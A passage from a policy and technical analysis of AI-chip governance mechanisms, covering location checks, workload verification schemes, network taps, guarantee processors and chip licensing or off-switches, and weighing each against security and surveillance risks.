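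The Center warns that the mechanism could give attackers a new way in. The Fund replies that the check would extend attestation functions already in the chips and would introduce "no new hardware vulnerabilities". That is probably true, but the check also adds software, a program that exchanges messages with outside servers. Even simple code of this kind can have flaws. The Heartbleed flaw was in code that did little more than return a message. The Center is therefore right that the check adds some exposure, though how much depends on where the program runs. If it runs as an ordinary program on the host machine, an attacker who exploits it gains some access to that machine, as with a flaw in any other program there, but still has to break into the chip.

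The Center's greater fear is that attackers could use the mechanism to disable chips. That would require a shutdown function, which a simple location check lacks. The Fund overstates its case here too when it says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring them. A company could still add one, and a later law could require it.

Both sides have a point about whether location checks would expose sensitive sites. A thief who learned that one H100 was within 80 km of Singapore would gain almost nothing, but a list covering thousands of data centres would be worth stealing. Hoefer, a government relations strategist, warned that tracking could broadcast sensitive sites instead of protecting them. The Fund answers that companies would hold the data and would notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.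 This avoids a single national database, but data held by companies can still be breached, as when Salt Typhoon reached wiretap systems run by phone companies.

The Fund's better answer is that secret sites need not respond to pings, because the bill would also accept on-site audits or a certificate from an American company that keeps secure control of the chips. A military data centre could then leave the software uninstalled, so it would not have a dormant function that intruders could activate, like the wiretap function at Vodafone Greece.

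The Fund also argues that location is less revealing than data operators already collect, such as each chip's power use, which can show when a company is training a model. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because an operator that records its own power use has not agreed to share the record.

A check for smuggling only has to establish which country a chip is in, so the Center's objection that timing is often unreliable for finding precise locations is correct but largely irrelevant. The Center's prediction of extra components and higher power consumption applies to new hardware, not to a software check.

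It is more convincing when it says, as Hoefer does, that knowing a chip's location is of little use by itself, since a Chinese company may still be using a chip that is at its declared address. The Commerce Department's remote access rules of November 2026 deal with that problem separately.

The two groups also make opposite predictions about trade. The Center expects tracked chips to lose customers to Chinese suppliers, while the Fund expects better checks to let Washington approve more exports. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would install Fleet Intelligence if that helped the customers get approval for chips. This gives the Fund's prediction some support from a seller with money at stake, but the company's willingness depends on the government granting approvals. Foreign governments may be harder to persuade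 than resellers. Transformer reports that the bill appears to have contributed to Chinese officials' questions about the security of Nvidia's chips.

A minimal location check gives the government the chip's location but no way to reach the data on it or use its functions, so it is not exceptional access. The closest comparison may be a customs declaration that the owner cannot forge. Owners may still resent the check, and a government that requires it should have a good reason, but the security case against Clipper does not apply to it.

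The Fund quotes Nvidia as writing that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". By Nvidia's own standard, Fleet Intelligence was clearly acceptable while it was optional. The new requirement meets that standard slightly less well, because a neocloud that depends on Nvidia cannot easily refuse.

### The five questions applied

A minimal check reports only the chip's identity and its greatest possible distance from a server. It reads no customer data and does not change what the chip does. It also needs little privileged code, because the chip can already sign messages and the new program can run outside the chip.

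Either side can start the exchange, and the choice affects security. If the landmark server starts it, the data centre has to accept unsolicited messages from outside. If the owner's machine starts it by requesting a random number from the landmark, the firewall can keep blocking such messages. In both cases the owner can log or refuse each exchange.

Neither a stolen chip key nor a stolen landmark key lets a thief read or alter a computation, but the location program's updates are an easily overlooked risk. If thousands of owners let the program update itself with high privileges, whoever holds the new key for signing updates can run code on all their machines, even though the feature itself only reports location. Owners can avoid this by reviewing open-source updates, installing them on their own schedule, and giving the program only the privileges it needs.

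Later growth is more of a concern, because even a minimal check creates a register and a routine of regular contact that would make the check easier to extend.

Fleet Intelligence scores a little worse than a minimal check because it also monitors the chips' health and performance. Nvidia offers it as a managed service, so those readings presumably reach the company. A regulator that wanted only locations could ask for a smaller program that sends nothing else.

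### From a report to a means of control

Small changes to the design could give outsiders much more knowledge or power:

| Choice | Keeps the check a report | Makes it more than that |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the software | The owner, who can read the code and log each exchange | A hidden program that the owner can neither inspect nor remove |
| How exact the answer is | The country or region | The building |
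| How often it runs | Every few days | Continuously |
| What the server can send | A random number | Commands or new code |
| Who holds the results | The company, which reports suspected diversion | A government agency with a live feed |
| What follows a failed check | Questions, then an inspection | The chip slows down or stops |

A hidden program would prevent honest owners from noticing misuse and do little to stop smugglers, who would soon learn of software present on every chip. The secret trackers in shipments differed because they went only into selected cargoes and left nothing behind in the chips.

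Continuous tracking adds little to enforcement. Moving thousands of chips to another country and installing them takes days at least, so a check every few days would catch the move almost as well as one every minute. Constant checks would record when machines were switched off or restarted, which might be useful to competitors and spies. A verifier could further reduce the risk of leaking this information by recording only whether each chip passed and deleting the reply times.

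Whether the connection can carry commands matters more than how precise or frequent the checks are. If the program accepts only a random number of fixed length, someone who takes over a landmark server can give false results but cannot send commands to a chip. If the same connection also carries instructions, an attacker could use any landmark to attack the chips it checks.

Automatically shutting down chips that fail the check would change the feature most, and it would be especially risky because network delays can make a chip in the right place look too far away. If a million chips take a daily check and 0.1% fail because of ordinary faults, that is 1,000 failures a day. In a system that only reports failures, most of those chips pass when the server tries again. An automatic shutdown would stop all 1,000, along with whatever they were running.

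An outage at a landmark server would be worse, because it would shut down every chip that server checks. If the million chips were spread evenly across the 100 to 500 servers in the IAPS estimate, each outage would shut down between 2,000 and 10,000 chips. An attacker could cause the same shutdown by knocking the server offline, without stealing any key.

Supporters of location checks have nevertheless considered this step. The IAPS paper describes "region locking", which would disable a chip or limit its capabilities if nobody could verify its location, and compares it to printer cartridges that work only in one part of the world. It also mentions a gentler precedent from mobile phones. Each phone sends the network a unique number, and the network operator can refuse service to a phone reported stolen. Nvidia could likewise withhold future sales or technical support from a customer whose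 chips had gone missing, without building anything into the chips that could disable them.

Foster wants to go further. In 2025 he told Reuters he planned a bill to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. In November 2026 he said he would introduce legislation in 2027 requiring advanced chips to have a valid licence before they could connect.

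## Checking what a chip is computing

A chip can stay at its declared address and still do work that a rule forbids, so some proposals also check the kind or amount of computation it has done. These checks reveal something about the owner's business as well as the hardware, so they come closer to reading content than using a timed signal to check location does.

### Why an inspector would ask

Some rules depend on how much computation a developer used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until a new administration revoked it in January 2025. Ansari points out that regulators have had to rely on the developers' own figures.

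An inspector can sometimes tell from the number of chips alone that a company has not reached the European threshold. If each chip averages 400 trillion operations a second, 1,000 chips need about 290 days to reach it, so a company that has owned 1,000 chips for a month cannot have done so. But 100,000 chips need only about three days, so the inspector would also have to know what they were computing.

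Treaties would give governments a stronger reason to check what chips are computing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that rival states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot tell whether others are doing the same. They add that checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace some bans on exports to whole countries. Their proposals cover only work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so they would not affect most companies' computing.

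O'Gara and colleagues distinguish three levels of checking. Compute accounting measures how much computation a chip has done. Workload classification separates AI work from other work, or training a model from running a finished one. Detailed verification establishes facts about the model or its training data, such as whether the data included material on building weapons.

A meter can count operations without any information about their purpose, but checking whether a dataset contains weapons material requires a program that reads the dataset. The designs below differ mainly in where that program runs and what information it can send out.

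### Workload certificates

A workload certificate is a signed summary of the code and data that a chip ran. It extends attestation from the firmware that starts a chip to the job that the chip then does. In the version that Baker and colleagues outline, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The operator loads a job and declares whether it is training or inference (running a finished model to answer requests). The declaration also states where in memory the model and the data will be.
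2. Trusted system software on the chips and their host machines compares the declaration with the code and data actually in use.
3. The software signs a certificate that identifies the code, the data and the result.
4. The chip adds one to a protected counter, so the operator cannot hide a certificate by deleting it.

Only a small file of digital fingerprints, a signature, and perhaps a count of operations leave the building. Nobody can reconstruct a dataset from its fingerprint, but an inspector can use the fingerprint to confirm a guess. For example, someone could compute the fingerprint of a public dataset and learn whether the operator had trained on it. The operator can prevent this by mixing a secret random value into the data before taking the fingerprint, and revealing the value only when it needs to prove something.

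*EnclaveX* (2026), a design for protecting AI work on rented machines, includes a similar function. Software in the operating system takes a fingerprint of the running AI program, signs it and sends it to a separate service. If the fingerprint matches the customer's policy, the service releases the decryption keys the program needs. This protects the customer because the customer writes the policy. If a government wrote it instead, the same check would let the government decide whether the work could go ahead.

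A fingerprint identifies the code but does not show what the code does. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could disguise a forbidden model as harmless-looking output. To catch this, the system software would have to analyze how data moves inside the machine, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. More thorough checking would require the software to read more of the owner's work, even if the certificate stayed the same length.

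The certificates also have to account for all of the chips' time. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and its certificates cover 6.9 million. The missing 300,000 chip-hours, about 4%, could be idle time and repairs, or about 417 chips working in secret all month. An inspector can rule out violations that would take more than 300,000 chip-hours without learning how the missing time was used.

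### Commit and sample

An operator can also keep detailed records of its work, give an inspector only their fingerprints, and produce individual records on request. If the operator altered a record later, it would no longer match its fingerprint. The inspector picks records at random and has a trusted machine repeat the work they describe.

For training, the operator saves regular snapshots of the model, and the trusted machine reruns the training between two consecutive snapshots. For inference, the trusted machine reruns a sample of users' requests. In both cases, it compares the result with the operator's record.

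In this design, raw data may leave the data centre, because the trusted machine can be somewhere else. Baker and colleagues describe a small group of computers that the inspector and the operator guard together. The inspector supplies and secures the machines, while the operator supervises their use and controls every connection out of the building. The machines can take in a great deal of data but send out only a short verdict.

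The inspector doesn't need to repeat everything. Suppose a share *p* of the records is false and the inspector checks *k* of them at random. The chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If 1% of the declared work is false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least some of it. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1% of records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one. These probabilities don't depend on the total amount of work, so 300 checks are as informative for a billion records as for a million.

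The inspector has to choose the sample of records after receiving the fingerprints. If the operator knew the sample in advance, it could make those records accurate and falsify the rest.

Random checks are good at finding widespread cheating but are likely to miss rare events. If one record in a million is false, 300 checks have about a 0.03% chance of finding it. An operator could also join the records of two different training runs, so that only the join was false. If one of 10,000 stretches of training contained the false join, checking 300 at random would find it 3% of the time. Baker and colleagues suggest running less compute-intensive tests on every stretch, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

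Repeating the work exactly is difficult too. AI chips may round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so the inspector has to tolerate small discrepancies. A dishonest operator could use these to smuggle out the results of secret work. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token, or word fragment, that a language model writes. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the total would be 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, with every chip fully busy and the operator controlling all the output. Software that makes chips repeat calculations exactly could remove nearly all of the room for hiding data this way.

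### Network taps and wiretaps

Sampling fails if the operator can leave work out of its records. To prevent this, Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every connection between the data centre and the outside world. The device would fingerprint all data going in and out, so the operator would struggle to get the results of undeclared work out without leaving a record.

They call the device's sensors network taps, and the resemblance to a wiretap is partly real. The device would normally sit just inside the gateway that decrypts incoming traffic, much as Ericsson's switches copied calls in the unencrypted core of the phone network. The main differences are in who receives the copy and who knows about it:

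| | Police wiretap | Verification tap |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the recording | The police | The operator, while the inspector holds fingerprints |
| Who chooses what to examine | The police, who name a target | The inspector, who samples at random |
| Who sees each request | The phone company, but not the target | The operator, but not necessarily its customers |
| What a thief could steal from the authorities | Calls and the list of targets | Fingerprints and a list of past checks |

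The operator can check everything the device sends to the inspector, a protection that phone companies' customers don't have against a wiretap. An optical splitter on the cable to the inspector gives the operator an identical copy of what the device sends. The operator can then compute the same fingerprints and confirm that the device sent nothing else.

An AI company can see that an inspector wants to rerun a particular conversation, but the customer who wrote it may never find out. No human has to read the text, though another computer would process it. Companies could at least tell customers in advance that inspectors may sample their conversations.

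The operator also has to keep every record that an inspector might ask for. Cankaya and colleagues would have it store the session keys for any traffic it encrypts inside the data centre. Abelson and colleagues objected to keeping such keys. Here the operator would hold them instead of a government, but a thief who broke into the archive could still read old conversations. Deleting records after a few weeks would limit the damage but give inspectors less time to check them.

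Besides monitoring traffic, the device rewrites parts of each message's addressing information and releases traffic on a fixed schedule, to stop the operator from hiding signals in the addressing or timing. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that it could also deliberately interrupt some connections, to mask messages that the operator might send by faking breakdowns. All the data centre's traffic would depend on the device, so anyone who took over its software might be able to cut the data centre off.

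Baker and colleagues consider a more intrusive tap, which would sit between the chips or servers and log random samples of the data itself. A tap carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could not keep everything, but even a sample would record content. These taps would also work only if the operator left the traffic unencrypted or shared the key, which makes them very close to exceptional access.

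### A guarantee processor beside the chip

Petrie and colleagues propose sealing a guarantee processor in with each AI chip. The processor would already have access to all the chip's traffic, so it could check the workload locally and report a conclusion without revealing the details.

The processors would do this by passing signed receipts to one another. Suppose three groups of chips contribute 2, 3 and 4 × 10²⁴ operations to the same model. Their processors add these up to 9 × 10²⁴ and produce a simpler receipt showing only that training took fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Only this receipt leaves the building. The inspector learns that the company kept to the limit, but not the exact total or anything about the model.

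Of the three designs, a guarantee processor therefore has access to the most information and sends out the least, like a phone app that scans messages before encrypting them. The owner has to trust that the processor will never send anything else.

It also works only for rules that a machine can apply. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a program that looks for security flaws, which behaves the same way whether its user wants to repair them or exploit them. For rules that need judgement, they suggest letting the inspector's representative study the detailed receipts in a controlled room and leave with only what they can remember. An AI agent could eventually replace the representative, and Baker and colleagues note that the operator could erase the agent's memory afterwards. Erasing it would protect the data, but if the agent devised its own tests, the operator could not know in advance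 what it would look for.

Ansari thinks engineers could protect one guarantee processor more easily than thousands of small meters spread across a chip. But the processor would be a single point of failure, and nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip down.

### How ready the designs are

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. Workload classification is currently deployable where the operator cooperates. Software that analyzed power use, network traffic and other signals identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

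Counting operations on the chip itself still requires R&D. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the necessary mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to become common enough. More broadly, Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature.

Simple forms of certificates are further along. Baker and colleagues mention a limited open-source version, and the UK's AI Security Institute has worked with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined on a trial of confidential safety tests using existing protected hardware. But *Beyond Training* (2026) found no company selling certificates that tie each output to the request, model and protected hardware behind it, and likewise rated them as requiring R&D. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how to certify the data used in a large training run.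 The work is spread over many chips, only some of which handle the training data directly, so no single chip can certify the whole dataset.

Researchers have defeated attestation hardware through physical attacks, so a valid signature should not be the only evidence in a dispute between rival states.

Commit-and-sample checking needs less from the AI chip, but its parts are also untried. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated their device in software but have not built it. The simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Commercial equipment already does similar work at close to the link's speed, and Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

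Sensors outside the chip may also provide evidence. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current that an Nvidia H200 draws, and cites recordings in which training is hidden among declared work for users. Unlike the earlier classification tests, these experiments at least address operators who cheat.

Governments that needed an answer sooner could send inspectors. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that most technical approaches needed years of research, but that inspections could often replace them. One of their more practical ideas is to limit the connections between groups of chips, so that each group could still answer users' requests but could not exchange data fast enough to join a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing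 any code. The limit restricts the owner, but someone with a stolen key could not tighten it remotely.

### Where a check becomes access

The five questions give a different ranking from the amount of data that leaves the building:

| Question | Workload certificate | Commit and sample | Guarantee processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it report, read or control? | Reports, after software on the machine reads the work | Reports fingerprints, and a trusted machine reads the sample | Reads everything and reports a verdict, with control as an option |
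| Who triggers it, and can the owner see and refuse? | Each job triggers it, and the owner can see the certificate | The inspector asks, and the owner has to hand over the record | The owner or an authority, depending on the settings |
| How far does one theft reach? | One chip for an identity key, or every chip that trusts a stolen software key | Every sample on a compromised trusted machine | Every chip that trusts a stolen firmware key |
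| Can an update enlarge it? | Yes, through the system software | Yes, through new tests, but the owner still supplies the data | Yes, through the firmware |
| How much privileged code does it add? | A good deal | None on the AI chip, though a network tap adds some beside it | The most |

Commit-and-sample checking adds the least systemic risk because it can work without changes to the AI chip, and because nobody sees a record until the owner produces it. Its main weaknesses are the archive and the trusted machine, which are both attractive targets for theft. Guarantee processors add the most risk, although they reveal the least when they work as intended.

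Any of these checks becomes exceptional access once raw data leaves the operator's control. Data can stay under the operator's control on supervised machines outside its building, but not as a copy in the inspector's office. Pass-or-fail answers reveal too little for an inspector to steal a model through them, since even 300 answers contain only 300 bits, while a one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion.

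An inspector who chooses the question can learn a secret even from a short answer. A treaty inspector can fairly ask whether a training run exceeded the limit, but asking whether any user mentioned a particular person is a search of private messages. A check therefore also becomes exceptional access if the inspector can change the query without the operator's knowledge.

Inspectors have good reason to keep their tests secret, because an operator who knows a test can prepare for it. Baker and colleagues would limit a secret test to a pass-or-fail result and restrict its access, for example by letting it run a model but not read individual weights. Those limits protect the model better than they protect its users. As a compromise, the inspector could give the operator a fingerprint of each test beforehand and reveal the test afterwards. The operator could not prepare for the test, but if it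 went beyond what the two sides had agreed, the operator could later prove it.

Replacing the checking code remotely would defeat both safeguards. After an update, a guarantee processor that once counted operations could search users' messages or send out raw data. The original plan for these processors included permanent limits on future rules, so that no update could make chips report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues now consider such limits probably infeasible in early versions. Engineers would have to define a backdoor precisely enough for a machine to recognise one, then write flawless code that nobody could change.

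According to one proposal, processors that only do verification and accept no forced updates would protect owners best. This is sensible advice, but it rules out the same proposal's option of blocking any chip that misses its regular update.

Petrie and colleagues also argue that verification alone would give states no new power to coerce anyone, and that a determined state can already carry out comprehensive surveillance, but this understates the change. A government that wants to search a data centre today has to send officers, hack in or get the company's help, all of which take effort and risk discovery. If it controlled the chips' firmware, it could search every chip at once, and the owners might not notice.

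### Letting both sides inspect the design

The best way to address these worries is to publish the design and let each side inspect the equipment. Baker and colleagues recommend that all parties use the same device, keep it as simple as possible, scan the finished units and take a random sample of them apart. The operator would also physically limit how much data the device could send. This would give owners far better evidence than Nvidia's customers have now, and anyone hiding a function in the device would have to get it past experts from rival governments.

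Inspectors must still confirm that the finished chip matches the published design. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which concluded that no single technique could give enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. They therefore designed their network device so that neither side has to trust the other's processors. Certificates depend much more on the AI chip itself. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s, if existing chips had irreparable flaws, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

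Openness also lets cheats study a published test for weaknesses. An inspection covers only one version of the software. Owners could refuse each update until both sides had examined it, but security fixes would then arrive late, and attackers could use the published code to find the flaws before they are fixed.

Mutual inspection protects only the parties who take part. Two governments could, for example, agree on a device that searches users' conversations, publish its full design and confirm that it works as described.

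## Licences and off-switches

A licence or an off-switch can stop a chip from working, so a technical fault or a bad decision can shut down the chips of an owner who has broken no rule. A faulty location check raises a false alarm, and a faulty workload check may expose an owner's data, but in either case the chip keeps working. Supporters want licences and off-switches because a smuggler who ignores reporting checks still has working chips.

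### Offline licensing in 2024

An offline licence is a signed permit, loaded onto a chip, that allows a limited amount of use before renewal. CNAS and RAND, another American research organisation, proposed such licences for AI chips in January 2024. O'Gara and colleagues describe RAND's version as a licence, a meter that counts how much the chip has done, and a "throttling action" that limits the chip once the licence runs out. According to Ansari, the chip would fall to 1% of its normal performance, so a ten-second job would take nearly 17 minutes.

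CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed a security module that would block a chip from operating unless it had current firmware and, where the rules required one, a current licence from the maker or a regulator. Intel already sold processors with a similar control, which kept some functions locked until the customer bought a licence.

A more detailed design came from James Petrie, who later led the work on guarantee processors. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a version that makers could add through a firmware update:

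1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number. The regulator signs a small file containing that number, a serial number for the licence, and the number of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work) that it allows.
2. The chip checks the signature and the identity number. It also checks that the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has used before, so the owner cannot use an old licence twice.
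3. The chip permanently records the serial number and adds the allowance to its meter.
4. The meter counts down while the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The chip needs no network connection, so staff at an offline site could collect the identity numbers, email them to the regulator from elsewhere and carry the licences in by hand.

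The security engineer Rohlf (2024) compared the RAND and CNAS proposals to the copy protection on films and games, and argued that they would have to be nearly perfect to be worth having. If every chip contained the same software flaw, a government that found it could unlock all its smuggled chips almost as easily as one. Lawful owners would install the fixes and still need licences, while smugglers would run their chips without licences.

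Petrie thought existing chips could support licensing within a year. In April 2026 Ansari rated a licence check built on the chips' existing functions as near-term, meaning it needed engineering but no new research. A version that could resist a government with physical access to the chips still required R&D. Congress meanwhile concentrated on the chips' location. According to CSIS, the draft Chip Security Act left performance throttling to a later study. The CAIS Action Fund says it opposes kill switches too. Foster's planned bill for 2027 would bring licensing back.

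### Thousands of small locks

A firmware licence depends on one check, so an attacker who defeats that check can use the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, September 2025) proposes spreading thousands of "security blocks" across the silicon instead. Each block would do a small but essential job, such as adding numbers or directing data, but only with authorisation.

To get authorisation, a block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the issuer. The issuer signs a licence for that number alone and sends it back. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which falls with every operation. The allowance starts at zero each time the chip powers on.

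A smuggler can disconnect a chip and put it in a shielded room where no "off" signal will reach it. An off-switch that works against smugglers therefore has to stop the chip when no signal arrives. Petrie calls this a dead man's switch, after the handle that stops a train if the driver lets go.

An attacker normally needs to find only one weakness, and the large number of blocks is meant to reverse that advantage. The attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them, then do the same to the next chip. Petrie would also vary the designs so that a flaw in one kind of cryptography would not compromise every block. Ten thousand blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an H100's area. The approach is a good answer to Rohlf's worry about a single cheap attack.

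However, redundancy only makes the licence harder for the owner to bypass. The issuer can still block use of the chip by withholding permission, because all the blocks wait for the same permission. More blocks also mean more parts that can fail. If each of 10,000 blocks had a one-in-a-million chance per year of a fault that spoils the chip's calculations, about 1% of chips would fail each year for that reason alone. Petrie accepts that flaws in the blocks could stop lawful use, but expects the methods that chip designers already use on other components to keep the risk low.

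The design also requires the issuer to sign a very large number of licences. In a calculation about random numbers, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day. That comes to 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. To sign at that rate, the issuer's computers would need constant access to the signing key.

Petrie proposes building the issuer's public key permanently into the circuit, so that a firmware update could not replace it. But nobody could then give existing chips a new key if the matching private key were stolen or lost.

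### A stolen key and a silent issuer

Someone with a stolen licence key can forge licences and defeat the export rule, but lawful chips keep running because a forged licence does not cancel a genuine one. The issuer's response could do more harm than the theft if the maker replaced the public key in the firmware, because every owner would then need a new licence at once.

An issuer that stops signing licences causes the opposite failure. Suppose a million chips have 30-day licences, with renewals spread evenly over the month, so that about 33,300 licences run out each day. A cyberattack that kept the issuer offline would stop a third of the chips after ten days and all of them after 30, without the attacker having to steal a key or touch a chip.

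Owners could protect themselves by renewing early. If a licence lasts *T* days and each owner renews *b* days before the old one runs out, adding the new allowance to what is left, an outage of *D* days stops this share of the chips:

(*D* − *b*) / *T*

The share is zero if the outage is shorter than the reserve, and it cannot exceed 100%. With a seven-day reserve, the ten-day outage stops 10% of the fleet instead of 33%. But a smuggler gets the same reserve, and can use it after the issuer refuses to renew:

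| Licence term | Reserve | Chips stopped by a ten-day outage | Longest a smuggled chip runs after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | None | 100% | 1 day |
| 30 days | None | 33% | 30 days |
| 30 days | 10 days | None | 40 days |
| 1 year | None | 2.7% | 1 year |

An outage may do more damage than the number of stopped chips suggests, because a training run uses many chips at once. If 3,000 chips share a run and their licences end on different days, the run loses 100 of them on the first day of the outage. Giving all the chips in a run the same renewal date would keep most runs going, but a third of runs would lose every chip.

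A power cut while the issuer was offline would be worse. In Petrie's 2024 design, a chip that loses power forfeits the rest of its current licence, though it could restart on a spare. Embedded blocks cannot use spares, because each licence is issued in response to a random number that the block has just generated. A data centre using them that lost power for a minute could not restart its chips until the issuer came back. Petrie suggests satellite links, couriers carrying storage devices and licences that last for days, but longer licences would not help once a power cut had reset a chip's allowance to zero.

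Each licence is tied to a particular chip or block, so a hostile government or an intruder who controlled the issuer could refuse licences to one company or country and keep everyone else's chips running. An outage, by contrast, stops chips indiscriminately. This selectivity makes refusal a more usable threat than a general shutdown. Ansari calls the power to disable chips remotely a single point of geopolitical leverage that many states would find unacceptable.

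### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia's 2025 statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, replies to policymakers who wanted hardware that could disable its chips remotely. It argues mainly that the chips are used for essential work in medicine, transport and finance, so a switch that could stop them would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Good security uses several layers of protection so that no single weakness can bring down a system, and Nvidia argues that a kill switch deliberately creates such a weakness.

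The company adds that governments and industry used to agree about this. When researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws in ordinary computer processors, governments and industry worked quickly to remove them. Nvidia says the law requires companies to fix vulnerabilities, and argues that nobody should now order them to build one. It cites Clipper as proof that built-in access weakens security and drives away users, and warns that buyers would stop trusting American technology. It also says governments have many other ways to protect their countries.

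Nvidia also rejects the comparison with features that find or erase a lost phone, because those are optional software that the user controls. It likens a hardware kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides the owner should not be driving.

Nvidia's points about a single weakness and about user control are sound, and the outage example supports them, but the rest of its case is weaker. It does not distinguish secret access from an openly announced licence, which an owner could plan around. Clipper is a loose comparison, since its known flaws did not expose users' calls. Nvidia also already has some of the dealer's power through its control of the firmware. In 2021 the company restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips, as Petrie notes in the 2024 paper. But Nvidia cannot stop a working chip merely by doing nothing. A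 chip with an expiring licence would stop unless the licence was renewed, like a car that needs a new code from the dealer every month. The car's owner would also have to worry about the dealer's computers failing.

### Phone locks, shared permission and longer licences

An activation lock makes a stolen phone useless without the owner's password. CNAS makes a similar comparison in its December 2024 paper. CNAS praises the security module in Apple's phones for deterring theft while protecting the customer, and contrasts it with Clipper. A data-centre company could have the same protection if its chips ran only with a key the company held. Thieves would gain nothing by stealing the chips, and losing the key would stop only that company's machines.

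Such a lock would not help enforce export controls, because the smuggler is usually the buyer. The shell company in Malaysia would have received the key along with its 2,400 chips and could have unlocked them in China. To prevent this, someone else would have to hold the key, and the lock would then no longer work like a phone's. Nvidia is right about the comparison with phones, but more because of who holds the key than because of the difference between software and hardware.

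Each licence could also require approval from several parties. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests that two-thirds of a group of regulators might have to sign, and CNAS would consider including companies as well as governments. As with keys shared among countries, this makes theft harder but lets more parties block a renewal. The chip's owner still has no power over approval unless some signatories represent owners.

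Ansari found no prototype of multi-party control and lists as an open problem what to do when a signatory doesn't respond. The signatories could agree to sign without an absent member after a deadline, but an attacker could then knock members offline to reduce the number of keys they need to steal.

Longer licences give owners more protection than either of these. With one-year licences, 97% of chips would keep running through a ten-day outage, and the issuer would sign far less often. Old chips may need long licences anyway. Petrie estimates that the permanent memory for recording used licences might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits, which would limit how many licences a chip could accept in its lifetime.

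Whether long terms are good enough depends on what the licence is for. Annual renewal could still discourage smuggling, because a smuggler who can expect at most a year's use from a chip will pay less for it. But it would be nearly useless for stopping a dangerous AI project within days. Stockpiled licences give owners a safety margin, but they would also let such a project continue after regulators stopped issuing new ones. Petrie therefore treats stockpiling as an attack, and suggests that regulators demand proof that owners have used their old licences before issuing more.

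### Hospitals, radar and military sites

Much of the essential equipment Nvidia gives as examples would fall outside a licensing rule even without a special exemption. CNAS intended operating licences mainly for data-centre chips, and the draft Chip Security Act leaves out consumer hardware and "edge devices" (computers that process data where they collect it). A processor inside a scanner or a radar set would probably fall under the edge-device exclusion.

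Hospitals are harder to exempt when they send their scans to a data centre, which may process them on the same model of chip that a company uses to train AI. Similarly, Scher and Thiergart note that cutting a data centre's power in an emergency would also stop any other important computing in the building, so they advise keeping that computing separate from the AI work. For hospitals, that would mean reserving particular machines, at some cost, and exempting both those machines and everything they rely on.

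Smugglers would also want the exempt chips most. If 1,000 hospitals each received permanent licences for 50 data-centre chips, and buyers diverted 5% of the chips, smugglers would get 2,500, slightly more than in the Malaysian case. That may be tolerable, because Petrie's off-switch is meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, and a hospital that asked for thousands would stand out. Exempting small numbers of chips for named sites therefore looks workable if somebody checks that the hospitals exist.

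Military sites have a different problem, because each renewal request reveals how many chips a site has and, if the licence is metered, roughly how heavily they are used. With embedded blocks, an isolated data centre would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers per chip, and its security staff could not easily rule out a hidden message in them.

Petrie proposes separate licence keys for separate batches of chips, to limit the damage if a key is stolen. A government could use this arrangement to sign licences for its own forces, which would then depend on nobody else. The United States could do this for its own forces without weakening its export rules. If it gave an ally the key to the ally's chips, it could no longer stop those chips from working, but if it kept the key, the ally's armed forces would need US permission to use them. Few defence ministries would accept that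 for anything important, so exemptions would probably spread to most friendly governments.

### The five questions and the remaining risk

Both the firmware licence and the embedded off-switch control the chip. CNAS stresses that a licence that expires on a predictable schedule is different from remote shutdown at will, which it does not advocate. This distinction holds for an annual licence, because the issuer cannot interrupt it and the owner has months to appeal, but it almost disappears for a licence that lasts half a day.

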